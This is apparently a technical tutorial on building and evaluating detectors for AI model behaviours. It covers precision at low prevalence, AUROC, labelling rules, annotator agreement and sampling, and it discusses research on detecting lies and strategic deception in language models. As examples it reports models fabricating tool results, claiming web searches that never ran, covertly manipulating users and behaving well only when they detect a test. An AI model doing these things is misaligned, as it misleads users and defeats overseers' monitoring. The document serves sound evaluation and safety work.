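# Building Detectors for Model Behaviours: Scarce Examples, Subgroup Discovery and Detection Metrics

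## What a behaviour detector is and how its errors are counted

A behaviour detector examines an AI model's input and output and scores whether a specified behaviour is present, such as citing a paper that doesn't exist or drawing a hand with six fingers. Companies that run AI models use detectors to count how often a behaviour occurs and to pick out individual outputs for blocking or review. The machine-learning conference ICLR used one to check the references in its 2026 submissions. It rejected papers with confirmed fabrications but also reported a significant rate of false alarms, according to *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark for citation-checking tools. False alarms are a bigger problem than they may seem because many of the behaviours worth detecting are rare.

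### What counts as a behaviour

A usable definition of "behaviour" should not depend on guessing what a model intends. Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, offer one that concerns outputs only. They treat a generative model M as a function that turns an input from a set X, plus some randomness from a source R, into an output in a set Y. A behaviour B is a second function, from the same inputs to a set of features F:

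M : X × R → Y

B : X → F

The features are the aspects of the output that someone wants to predict. For a text-to-image model, B might map each prompt to the probability that the picture contains at least one dog. For a language model, B might be a yes-or-no prediction of whether the text will get stuck repeating itself. A behaviour in this sense is a rule about one limited aspect of what the model does across many inputs, so a single odd reply does not establish one.

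Holtzman and colleagues measure how much a behaviour B explains by its mutual information with the model's output, which is the number of bits by which knowing B reduces uncertainty about the output. They also want behaviours to be short to describe, because if we ignore the model's randomness, a complete copy of the model M (B = M) scores perfectly but explains nothing. The score also depends on which inputs people give the model, since a rule that predicts the output well on ordinary questions may fail on long strings of gibberish.

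A detector scores individual outputs. For the dog behaviour, it would score one finished picture for the presence of a dog. The share of dog pictures among many generated from the same prompt estimates B for that prompt. Averaging B over the prompts people actually send gives the prevalence, the share of all outputs in which the behaviour is present. The prevalence changes with the mix of prompts, even if the model stays the same.

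### Four kinds of detector

The simplest detector is a fixed rule, a short program that applies a test written in advance. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, used one to find AI agents that reported results from tools they had never run. The rule flagged a record if the agent claimed a tool result in its final answer but the step log contained no tool output. It rarely flagged a record wrongly, but it missed about a third of the cases that a language-model judge identified. Some of that gap came from a disagreement over whether to count answers that were only placeholders. Excluding them raised the share caught from 66% to 73%.

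A grader is a language model that labels outputs according to written criteria. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) studies what agents do when a tool returns nothing usable. Its grader receives the tool's actual response along with the agent's reply, and labels the reply as an honest report of the failure, an unfaithful refusal, a hedged answer or a fabrication.

Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples instead of instructions. They can take little compute to run, but they can also learn the wrong thing. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) trained classifiers to recognise ten kinds of covert manipulation in chatbot replies. When the manipulation appeared in a context absent from the training data, performance collapsed for several of the ten kinds, and the classifiers often flagged harmless replies that shared vocabulary or style with manipulative ones.

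A probe is also a small trained classifier, but its input is the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. Probes can be useful because the model's outputs alone may not reveal everything a monitor needs. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, cite this as their reason for testing how few examples a probe can learn from.

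Different kinds of detector make different errors on the same task. In HALLMARK, a fixed rule that only checks whether a reference's digital identifier resolves caught 22% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 4% of the valid ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, grading without a lookup tool, caught 84% and wrongly flagged 41%. A cascade used a more elaborate rule-based tool to settle the clear entries and passed only the uncertain ones to GPT-5.1. It caught 97% and wrongly flagged 4%. Kim and colleagues treat the cascade's result as an upper bound because they developed the rule-based tool alongside the benchmark.

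### A worked case: the search that never happened

In an invented example, an assistant sometimes tells its user that it searched the web when it did not. It does this in 20 of every 100,000 turns (a turn is one reply), so the behaviour's prevalence is 0.02%.

Real rates can be higher or lower than this. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues ran graders over ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. Per 100,000 turns, the graders flagged 206.8 in which the model misstated tool outputs or invented tool-backed results, 35.2 in which it used the browser as a calculator but acted as though it had run a search, and 8.3 in which it falsely claimed to be working in the background. Williams and colleagues note that their graders, though validated, may be imperfect.

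A turn with the false claim is a positive, and any other turn is a negative. Suppose the detector flags 90% of the positives (its recall) and 0.1% of the negatives (its false-positive rate). This false-positive rate is optimistic. The thirteen independent tools that Kim and colleagues compared had rates from 4.3% to 70.2%, though on a different task.

Over one million turns there are 200 positives and 999,800 negatives, and a confusion table sorts them by what the detector did:

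| | False search claim present | Absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | about 1,000 | about 1,180 |
| Not flagged | 20 | about 998,800 | about 998,820 |
| Total | 200 | 999,800 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged turns that are positives. Here it is 180 out of 1,180, or about 15%. A reviewer will discard more than five false alerts for every real case, even though the detector is wrong on only about one turn in a thousand.

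Accuracy, the share of all turns that the detector gets right, is close to useless here, because the detector in the table scores about 99.90% and one that never flagged anything would score 99.98%. Counting every flag as a case would put the behaviour's rate at 118 per 100,000 turns, nearly six times the true rate.

### Precision from three numbers

The same arithmetic works for any detector. The flagged positives make up recall × prevalence of all turns, and the flagged negatives make up the false-positive rate times everything else. So:

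precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

For the false-search detector, the numerator is 0.9 × 0.0002 = 0.00018. The denominator adds 0.001 × 0.9998, or about 0.0010, to that figure, which gives a precision of 0.153. This calculation is Bayes' rule. Srivastav and colleagues used it to recalculate their graders' results at lower prevalences, and precision that was high on an evenly split test set dropped.

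When positives are this rare, reducing the false-positive rate can improve precision far more than increasing recall can. Perfect recall would raise the false-search detector's precision only from 15% to 17%, because it would add just 20 true alerts. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its current value, with recall unchanged, would raise precision to 64%.

Prevalence has the largest effect, and the builder of a detector does not control it. The table below holds recall at 90% and the false-positive rate at 0.1%, and varies only the prevalence. Two rows use the GPT-5.4 rates given above.

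| Prevalence | Precision | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (a balanced test set) | 99.9% | 0.001 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 0.207% (misstated or invented tool results) | 65% | 0.5 |
| 0.02% (the false-search case) | 15% | 5.6 |
| 0.0083% (false claims of background work) | 7% | 13 |

A precision figure therefore means little without the prevalence. Recall and the false-positive rate are easier to compare across datasets, since recall is calculated only from the positives and the false-positive rate only from the negatives. Kim and colleagues based their comparison on these two measures because the proportion of faulty references differs between the parts of their benchmark.

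### Thresholds and AUROC

Most fixed rules return yes or no. Probes, trained classifiers and some graders produce a score, so someone must choose a threshold, and the detector flags any output that scores at or above it. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but increases misses.

Scores can be on any scale. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) compares probes with language-model classifiers on conversations split into chunks. A probe's score for a chunk is the highest value it gives to any token (a word or piece of a word) in that chunk, while a language-model classifier gives a whole number from 0 to 100. To make the two comparable, the study uses benign conversations to set each detector's threshold within a fixed budget of false positives. A minor drawback of whole-number scores is that ties can leave part of this budget unused. If many benign conversations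 score 70 and the budget has room for only some of them, the threshold has to go above 70.

Researchers often compare detectors before choosing a threshold by using the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve, AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. A detector that scores at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

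McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove an identity that makes clear why prevalence drops out:

AUROC = 1 − (the false-positive rate at a threshold equal to a positive's score, averaged over all positives)

Suppose two positives score 0.9 and 0.6, and four negatives score 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. No negative scores above 0.9, so the false-positive rate at that threshold is 0. One of the four negatives scores above 0.6, so the rate at that threshold is 0.25. The average of the two rates is 0.125, and the AUROC is one minus that average, or 0.875. Counting pairs gives the same answer, since the positive scores higher in seven of the eight positive-negative pairs.

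If we replace each negative with a thousand copies of itself, one negative in four still scores above 0.6, and the AUROC is still 0.875. But precision at a threshold of 0.6 falls from two true alerts out of three to two out of 1,002. The identity doesn't include prevalence because the false-positive rate is a share of the negatives, however many there are.

In experiments that varied prevalence across six models, *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) also found that precision changed with prevalence, while AUROC stayed flat apart from small fluctuations when positives became extremely rare. In one simulation with few positives from *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to validating image-analysis systems, AUROC is 0.95 but average precision, which summarises precision across thresholds, is only 0.32.

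A detector can therefore have a high AUROC even when most of its alerts are false. The false-search detector, for example, has a recall of 90% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This fixes only one point on its ROC curve, and the area under a curve through that point can be anywhere from about 0.90 to 0.9999. Precision at that threshold is 15% for all such curves. A real detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.879 but a precision under 8% when attacks made up 2% of cases.

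AUROC is unaffected by prevalence only if the kind of negatives in the test set stays the same. A turn in which the assistant truthfully says it ran a search is a hard negative, because it looks much like a turn in which the claim is false. A test set with a larger share of hard negatives will usually produce a lower AUROC.

Researchers disagree about which metric to report when positives are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that ROC plots mislead readers when negatives far outnumber positives, and they prefer to plot precision against recall. McDermott and colleagues reject the common view that the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is the better metric whenever positives are rare. They show that AUPRC gives more credit for fixing mistakes among high-scoring outputs, and that it can favour groups in which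 positives are common at the expense of groups in which they are rare. They argue that the choice of metric should depend on how the detector will be used.

The two positions differ little in practice for a detector whose alerts go to human reviewers. AUROC is reasonable for comparing candidate detectors early on, but before anyone relies on the alerts, the detector should be judged on its recall and precision at the chosen threshold and at the behaviour's expected prevalence in deployment.

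### Metadata, subgroups and the order of the work

Rare behaviours are seldom spread evenly over inputs. Metadata are the attributes that people record or compute for each example, such as the language of a conversation. A subgroup, which much of the literature calls a slice, is the set of examples that share certain metadata values, such as all turns in Portuguese for which the search tool was switched off. Cabrera, Fu and colleagues (2023) present *Zeno*, a tool for this kind of analysis, and give the example of a classifier of cats and dogs that does worse on dogs with pointy ears. Its overall accuracy would hide this weakness.

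Subgroups matter because a detector's precision depends on prevalence. If false search claims cluster in one subgroup, prevalence is higher there, so a larger share of the detector's alerts will be correct even if its error rates are the same. That subgroup is also a better place to look for examples.

The work of building a detector then runs roughly in this order:

1. Define the behaviour tightly enough that two people would label the same turn the same way, and label some turns.
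2. Find out why positives are scarce. Rarity is the obvious reason: 5,000 turns drawn at random would contain, on average, a single false search claim.
3. Collect what real cases there are, and estimate how common the behaviour is.
4. Make artificial examples where real ones run short, and train on the mixture if the detector needs training.
5. Search the metadata for subgroups where the behaviour concentrates, creating new metadata if the logs hold too little.
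6. Choose how to score the failure, which differs between text and images.
7. Test the finished detector on a holdout set, labelled examples that nobody used to choose the subgroup, the detector or the threshold.

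## Defining the behaviour and labelling examples

The first sign of a behaviour is often a complaint. A user might say that the assistant "makes up its research", which could mean that it invents sources, misquotes real ones or claims searches it never ran. Each of these needs different evidence to check, so someone has to pick one and turn it into a yes-or-no question about a particular piece of output. The false-search detector covers only claims of searches that never ran.

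### Choosing what gets a label

The unit of labelling is the piece of output that receives a single label, such as one turn, a whole conversation, one action by an agent or one region of an image. Six-fingered hands are easiest to label one hand at a time, because a picture of a crowd may contain thirty hands, only one of which has six fingers. For an agent that deletes the wrong file, the natural unit is the single action.

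Rates for different units, such as turns and conversations, are not comparable. Williams and colleagues had each grader label only the final assistant turn, so their results are rates per turn. If 0.02% of turns contain a false search claim and the claims occur independently, about 0.2% of ten-turn conversations contain at least one.

The unit being labelled can also change the label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give an example from *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether models say what they believe. A visitor asks a model working for a church whether the staff know of any rodents. The model admits that they do, but invents reassuring details, including a pest-control firm. MASK's label covers only one proposition, whether the staff are aware, so the reply counts as honest. A grader that read the whole transcript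 called it a lie. Smith and colleagues found low agreement between the two kinds of label in general, although they think this matters less for MASK's original purpose of comparing models' overall honesty.

For the false-search detector, each label covers one turn, but annotators (the people or models who assign labels) also need to see the earlier turns and the tool-call log. Annotators can agree and still be wrong if they all lack the same evidence. Gurram had three people judge 100 agent records against descriptions of the tasks, without the correct tool outputs, and they were unanimous on 91. A program that did use the tool outputs disagreed with the majority on 18 of the 85 records it could check. The outputs supported the program in 16 of those cases, and the other two were ambiguous. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool, and the annotators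 had marked it correct.

### Rules and borderline cases

A first rule for the false-search case might label a turn positive if the assistant says or clearly implies that it searched the web, but the log contains no search. This rule works for the easy turns, but three harder ones show where it needs more detail.

Suppose the assistant says "I searched, and the museum opens at nine", and the log contains a search that returned a blank page. The assistant invented the opening time but did run the search, so the turn is a hard negative. Such turns may not be rare. In the tests in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, 45.3% of replies were dishonest when the tool reported success but returned something empty, corrupted or otherwise unusable, while none were dishonest when the tool reported an error. Marking these turns positive would mix two failures that probably need different fixes.

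In another turn, the model writes a search request and a finished answer in the same output. The surrounding software accepts the answer and never runs the search. Gurram found this pattern in 462 of 469 records in which a proprietary model had made no tool call. The turn is a positive because the user has read about a search that did not happen. The rule should depend on whether a search ran, regardless of whether the model requested one.

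In the last case, the assistant runs no search in the current turn but refers to one it ran two turns earlier. "The search I ran earlier gave nine o'clock" is true, so it is labelled negative, while "I've just checked again" is false and is labelled positive.

With these decisions added, the rule reads:

- **Positive:** the turn says or clearly implies that the assistant ran a web search, and no search matching that claim had run by the time of the reply.
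- **Negative:** offers or promises to search, accurate references to an earlier search, and true claims of a search that returned nothing useful, whatever the assistant then made up.
- **Unlabelled:** turns for which the log is missing or incomplete.

### Labelling the same items, then revising

*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which several people label the same pilot set, measure how often they agree and refine the guidelines to remove ambiguities. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) allows a revision only when a review of the documents finds a recurring, repairable fault in the written rules. If the rule was clear and the annotator misapplied it, the rule stays. It also stays if similar documents already have inconsistent reference labels, because a rewrite would only help annotators reproduce the inconsistency.

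Some disagreements arise because nobody has decided a question, such as whether "recent reports suggest" implies a search. Better wording won't help until someone who knows what the detector is for decides. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), a language model rewrites the rules, but every criterion must come from an expert's answers about disputed examples, and anything the expert did not settle stays unsettled.

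Random turns contain few borderline cases, so it helps to search for them. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) recommends having several models label the texts and sending people the ones on which the models disagree. It excludes models that agree with people much less than people agree with each other, since their disagreements may reflect poor ability instead of an ambiguous rule. The method won't find cases that all the models get wrong in the same way.

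*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) advises measuring agreement again after each round of changes to the rules. Using a fresh batch of turns is a fairer test, because the new rules were written to fit the old batch.

### Cohen's kappa when positives are rare

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. Cohen's kappa adjusts this for chance:

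κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random but used each label at their usual rate. According to *AdversaBench* (2026), people usually call kappa values above 0.8 strong and values from 0.6 to 0.8 moderate.

Suppose two annotators label the same 1,000 turns:

| | B: present | B: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
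| A: present | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| A: absent | 5 | 989 | 994 |
| Total | 6 | 994 | 1,000 |

They agree on 990 turns, or 99%. But each says "absent" 99.4% of the time, so chance alone would produce about 98.8% agreement (0.006 × 0.006 + 0.994 × 0.994). Kappa is (0.99 − 0.988) / (1 − 0.988), or 0.16 when calculated with the unrounded chance agreement. If the same ten disagreements occurred in a sample with 495 agreed positives and 495 agreed negatives, kappa would be 0.98.

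Feinstein and Cicchetti described this effect in 1990, and it is common in work on AI behaviour. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one kind of violation, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two kinds that hardly ever occurred. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) includes a set of 320 prompts that all received the same consensus label from its five model judges. Average agreement was 98.9%, but kappa was uninformative.

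Researchers disagree about whether to use kappa on imbalanced labels. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) drops kappa on skewed sets and reports raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) chose kappa for its presumed robustness to imbalance, because most labels were expected to be negative.

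The low kappa in the table partly reflects real disagreement. Between them, the two annotators marked 11 turns as positive but agreed on only one, which is poor agreement on the turns the detector is meant to find. PABAK, which for two labels is twice the raw agreement minus one, gives 0.98 for both samples, and AC1 gives 0.99 for the skewed one, so reporting either instead of kappa would hide this disagreement. However, kappa is very unstable with so few positives. If annotator B changed one label to match A's "present", kappa would rise from 0.16 to 0.30.

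Publishing all four counts is safer. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside kappa, which helps but doesn't separate agreement on positives from agreement on negatives. Annotators should also label an enriched sample, with enough likely positives to test whether they recognise the behaviour. The resulting kappa applies only to that sample, since it would be different at the prevalence in deployment.

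### How wrong labels outnumber real cases

Annotators' false positives add up in the same way as a detector's. If a million turns contain 200 false search claims, annotators who find all 200 but wrongly mark one in a thousand of the other turns will label about 1,200 turns positive, and about 1,000 of those labels will be wrong. At an error rate of one in 5,000, about half of the positive labels would still be wrong.

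Most of the positive examples a classifier learned from would be errors. These labels would also distort testing, because a perfect detector would flag the 200 real cases and none of the 1,000 mistakes, and its recall would appear to be 17%. Missed positives do much less damage to the training data. If the annotators overlooked 20 of the 200 real cases, that would add only 20 wrong labels to nearly a million negatives.

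The easiest remedy is to have someone reread every turn labelled positive, which is manageable with 1,200 turns. If the second reader keeps all the real cases and rejects 95% of the mistakes, 50 mistakes remain and 80% of the positives are correct. Real second readers may do worse, since a turn that misled one person is more likely to mislead another. An analyst who knows the error rates can correct a prevalence estimate, but the correction does not show which labels are wrong.

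Published datasets can have far higher error rates than one in a thousand. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) checked part of Liars' Bench, a 2025 test set for lie detectors. That part labels a model as lying if the model answers a question correctly under harmless phrasings but wrongly when a correct answer appears to help someone do harm. The model they used as a checker disagreed with the answer key in 13% of the samples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lying. The checker may have made mistakes, but where the answer key is wrong, an answer labelled as a lie may be correct.

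### When the label depends on belief or intent

We can label a false claim about a search by checking the log, without knowing what the assistant believed. Strategic deception is much harder to label. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind define it as systematic attempts to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. They argue that testing a deception detector requires examples we can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that we don't currently have enough of them. They give three reasons.

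Deceptive behaviour may be a conditioned response rather than an attempt to create a false belief. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play has misled its owner, but it may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. One test is whether it gives up when the owner is clearly sceptical. Similarly, a model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. Distinguishing conditioned responses from intentional deception requires experiments that vary what the model knows about its audience and check whether its behaviour changes. A test set that mixes the two could give misleading results, since they may have little in common inside the model.

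Role-play can also make labels doubtful. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with something like a scene from a thriller, including a description of its own posture. MASK would count the reply as dishonest, but a novelist who writes a lying character is not deceiving the reader. Smith and colleagues asked models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, and the larger and newer models mostly answered that they were implausible. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question itself may have biased the answers toward suspicion.

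A prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, and it was then very hard to convince otherwise. When they told it only to *pretend* to be Qwen, "You can stop roleplaying now" was enough to restore its usual identity. So a model that contradicts what it said in another conversation may be sincere both times. This is a serious problem for any labelling method that records a belief in a neutral setting and assumes it persists under pressure.

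A more general difficulty underlies all three. We can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because we have a good idea of what it wants. We are unsure about both the beliefs and the goals of language models, and a chatbot that only produces text takes few actions that could contradict its words.

### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways round the problem, and think that each is useful but insufficient.

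1. **Detect known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent.** Known falsehoods are easier to elicit, but the annotator must still separate them from honest mistakes and trained reflexes, decide whether fiction counts, and check that the prompt has not changed the belief.
2. **Take labels from the model's written reasoning.** A model that writes out a plan to deceive gives fairly clear evidence. But this method labels all unwritten deception as honest, so it cannot distinguish a deception detector from one that merely notices deceptive language. Future models may also reason in ways that people can't read.
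3. **Train a known belief into a model.** Researchers can train a model on invented documents that treat some claim as true, but the belief does not always take hold, especially if it is implausible. Checking whether it has is the original problem again. It becomes harder if they also train the model to hide the belief.
4. **Study deception in realistic tasks.** An agent's actions can provide better evidence of its beliefs than conversation does. They also have more possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in these settings at all.
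5. **Train on simple cases and hope that the detector generalises.** It might. Without confident examples of strategic deception, though, nobody can test whether it has, and a developer would need that evidence before pausing a deployment because of an alarm.

The fifth point is hard to answer. The others mostly show that labels will be uncertain, but uncertainty is a matter of degree. Smith and colleagues themselves expect that strategic deception can be identified in principle.

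### Labelling lies instead of deception

Some researchers have taken the first workaround and made lying their target. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, without requiring a plan or a motive.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, built about 200,000 labelled examples by asking a model a question neutrally, asking it again under pressure, and treating a contradiction as a candidate lie. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates with access to the correct answers, and about 25% of the labels changed. They defend the method by arguing that if a model says one thing when asked neutrally, says the opposite under pressure, and insists on it when challenged, something has gone wrong whether or not we call it lying.

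Their written rules instruct the judge not to infer intent, yet define omission as "deliberately" leaving out important information, which shows how hard it is to keep intent out. Their check on the judge was also small, with one human annotator and about ten examples in most categories. Hopkins and colleagues accept much of the criticism from Smith and colleagues. They say that a model playing a public-relations role may really hold different beliefs while in that role. If so, the label is wrong and the detector learns to recognise a change of context. They suggest this as one reason their trained detectors reached an AUROC of 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones.

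Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, tried to verify the beliefs directly. They reviewed seven families of models that other researchers trained to show hidden behaviours, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. One model, trained to believe secretly that its user was female, still assumed a male user 23% of the time. They then trained 13 models of their own and kept only responses whose written reasoning contained the hidden belief. They also tested some of these models on new tasks in which the belief mattered indirectly, such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The better of their two base models applied the trained gender in 78% of cases.

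This is stronger evidence of belief than most earlier work had, but it limits the test set to lies that some method can catch, because proving that a model holds a hidden belief already means detecting the lie. A judge that read the models' reasoning achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on these models. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of negatives correctly passed, so guessing scores 0.5. Cooney and colleagues attribute part of the judge's score to having selected the examples by reading the same reasoning. The detectors that did not read the reasoning scored between 0.50 and 0.65.

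Labelling examples for lying rather than deception therefore avoids having to determine the model's motive, but what the model believes remains uncertain. How much this matters depends on the detector's purpose. Cooney and colleagues describe a "strong hope" that a detector could support confident claims about what a model believes, which requires verified beliefs. Their "weak hope", which does not require them, is that a detector could help auditors catch bad behaviour even if it responds to something merely correlated with lying.

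For the false-search detector, "the assistant claimed a search that never ran" is a better label than "the assistant lied about searching", because an annotator can check the first against the log. Behavioural labels like this are enough for many failures. Smith and colleagues say that developers can measure and reduce flattery, for example, without determining the model's intent. They worry instead about a model that detects that it is being tested and behaves well for that reason, since its outputs during the test would contain no bad behaviour for annotators to label.

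## Why representative examples are hard to collect

Even when annotators agree perfectly on what a false search claim is, they may have almost none to label. If false search claims occur in 20 of every 100,000 turns, a random sample of 10,000 turns contains two on average. It has about a 13.5% chance of containing none, because each turn has a 0.9998 chance of being negative and 0.9998^10,000 ≈ 0.135. Collecting 100 positives takes about 500,000 turns on average, and a 95% chance of getting at least 100 requires about 585,000.

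These figures assume a representative sample, in which inputs appear as often as they do in the population the detector will run on. Rarity is only one reason such samples are hard to get, and the usual substitutes have their own errors.

### The rule of three

An empty sample doesn't show that a behaviour is absent. If the prevalence is p, the chance that n independent turns contain no positives is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest prevalence that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing:

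(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After zero sightings in n trials, a 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 0 to 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when the rate p is small.

If a sample of 10,000 turns contains no examples of a behaviour, the upper bound on its rate is 30 per 100,000. The true rate of false search claims is 20 per 100,000, so the sample cannot rule it out. Drug-safety researchers use the same rule for side effects that no trial participant had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups. However, the bound is much looser for small subgroups. If only 500 of the 10,000 turns were in Portuguese, the bound for Portuguese turns would be 600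 per 100,000.

The rule also implies that if a behaviour occurs at rate p, a sample of 3/p turns has about a 95% chance of containing at least one positive. The table applies this to the false-search case and three of the GPT-5.4 rates given earlier.

| Behaviour | Rate per 100,000 turns | Turns for a 95% chance of at least one | Turns for 100 on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstated or invented tool results | 206.8 | 1,450 | 48,000 |
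| Browser used as a calculator | 35.2 | 8,500 | 284,000 |
| False search claims (invented case) | 20 | 15,000 | 500,000 |
| False claims of background work | 8.3 | 36,000 | 1.2 million |
| A behaviour in one of every 200,000 turns | 0.5 | 600,000 | 20 million |

All of this assumes that someone would notice any positive in the sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If a grader catches only half of false search claims, zero flags in 10,000 turns gives a bound of 60 per 100,000 rather than 30.

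Williams and colleagues made a more cautious calculation when they tested whether GPT-5.4 had introduced any new kind of misbehaviour. They assumed that they would notice a new type in their audit only if it appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 turns, and they allowed for up to ten such types. On those assumptions, the lowest rate they could rule out was 2.86 per 100,000 turns, compared with 0.43 under the rule of three.

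### Logs that researchers cannot use

A large AI company handles far more than 500,000 conversation turns, but few people are allowed to read them. Sheahan and Carroll point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026) that companies usually can't share private conversations with outside researchers.

Even a company's own staff see only part of the traffic. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, used ChatGPT conversations only from users who allow their data to be used for improving models. They excluded temporary chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, and traffic from the developer interface and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They also excluded conversations with file attachments, which their software could not process. They say their rates best represent the remaining traffic. If an assistant were especially prone to false search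 claims when asked to check an attached report against the web, even a large sample of that traffic would not show it.

The logs that remain may also lack what a labeller needs. Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations. One said that their data "was not created for how we use it". A billing log, for instance, might record that a turn happened but not which tools ran. Another practitioner, who worked on large general-purpose models, accepted training data only if its legal status was clear, and called the difficulty of establishing this at scale a blocker. This would matter for a detector that needs training, because a team may be allowed to read an example but not to train on it.

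### Events that destroy their own record

In the interviews, a product owner who analysed data from vehicle fleets said that the most severe crashes destroy the vehicle's recording hardware. The team could study 10,000 crashes and believe it understood them, while lacking "the 10% most important crashes", which by the product owner's account made up 95% of the fatal accidents. Taken literally, those figures mean that the share of fatal crashes in the recorded data would be about 18 times lower than the true share. Collecting data from more crashes would not help, because the most severe ones would still destroy the hardware.

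The labelling rule for false search claims sets aside any turn whose tool log is missing, which could also make the collected examples less representative. Suppose an outage stops both searches and logging. The assistant might be unusually likely to claim a search it didn't run during the outage, but annotators would have to skip those turns. A team can at least count the missing logs and check whether they cluster around outages.

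Using a model to search for examples can also leave some out. An automotive engineer told Gopinath and colleagues that people could not check every annotation, so the team used a trained model to pick out suspicious ones. The model had been trained on annotations of the same kind, so it could miss errors it had never learned to recognise. A grader used to collect positives can miss some in the same way, which leaves them out of the collection.

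The interviews are better evidence that these problems occur than of how common they are, because the sample leaned towards the car industry and the researchers recruited partly through their own professional networks.

### Prompts chosen for difficulty

When a behaviour is rare, developers can reuse inputs that have already caused problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September 2026, includes tests built from conversations that earlier models handled badly, and another built from conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests do not represent those in ordinary traffic.

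One of the tests is close to the false-search case. The model gets a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. The test measures how often the final message fails to acknowledge this. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. A test like this is a good way to collect candidate positives, although a reply can fail to mention the missing tool without claiming that the model searched.

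A sample of turns in which the search tool was unavailable can't tell us how common false search claims are, because that also depends on how often the tool is unavailable in real use. Suppose a model falsely claimed to have searched in 20% of these turns. If the tool was down for one turn in 1,000, the outages would produce 20 false claims per 100,000 turns. If it was down for one turn in 10,000, they would produce two. We can still estimate prevalence from an enriched sample if we know each turn's chance of being selected, but nobody knows that chance for errors that users happened to report.

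### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues designed Deployment Simulation, the method behind the GPT-5.4 rates above, to avoid hand-picked prompts. It forecasts how often a model will misbehave before the company releases it:

1. Draw user turns uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that user message and discard the rest.
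2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit over the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Fix a grader prompt for each tracked category. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories, from sexual content to lying about tools. The method generates only one reply per conversation, so it misses how users would adapt to the new model. However, early trials with several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

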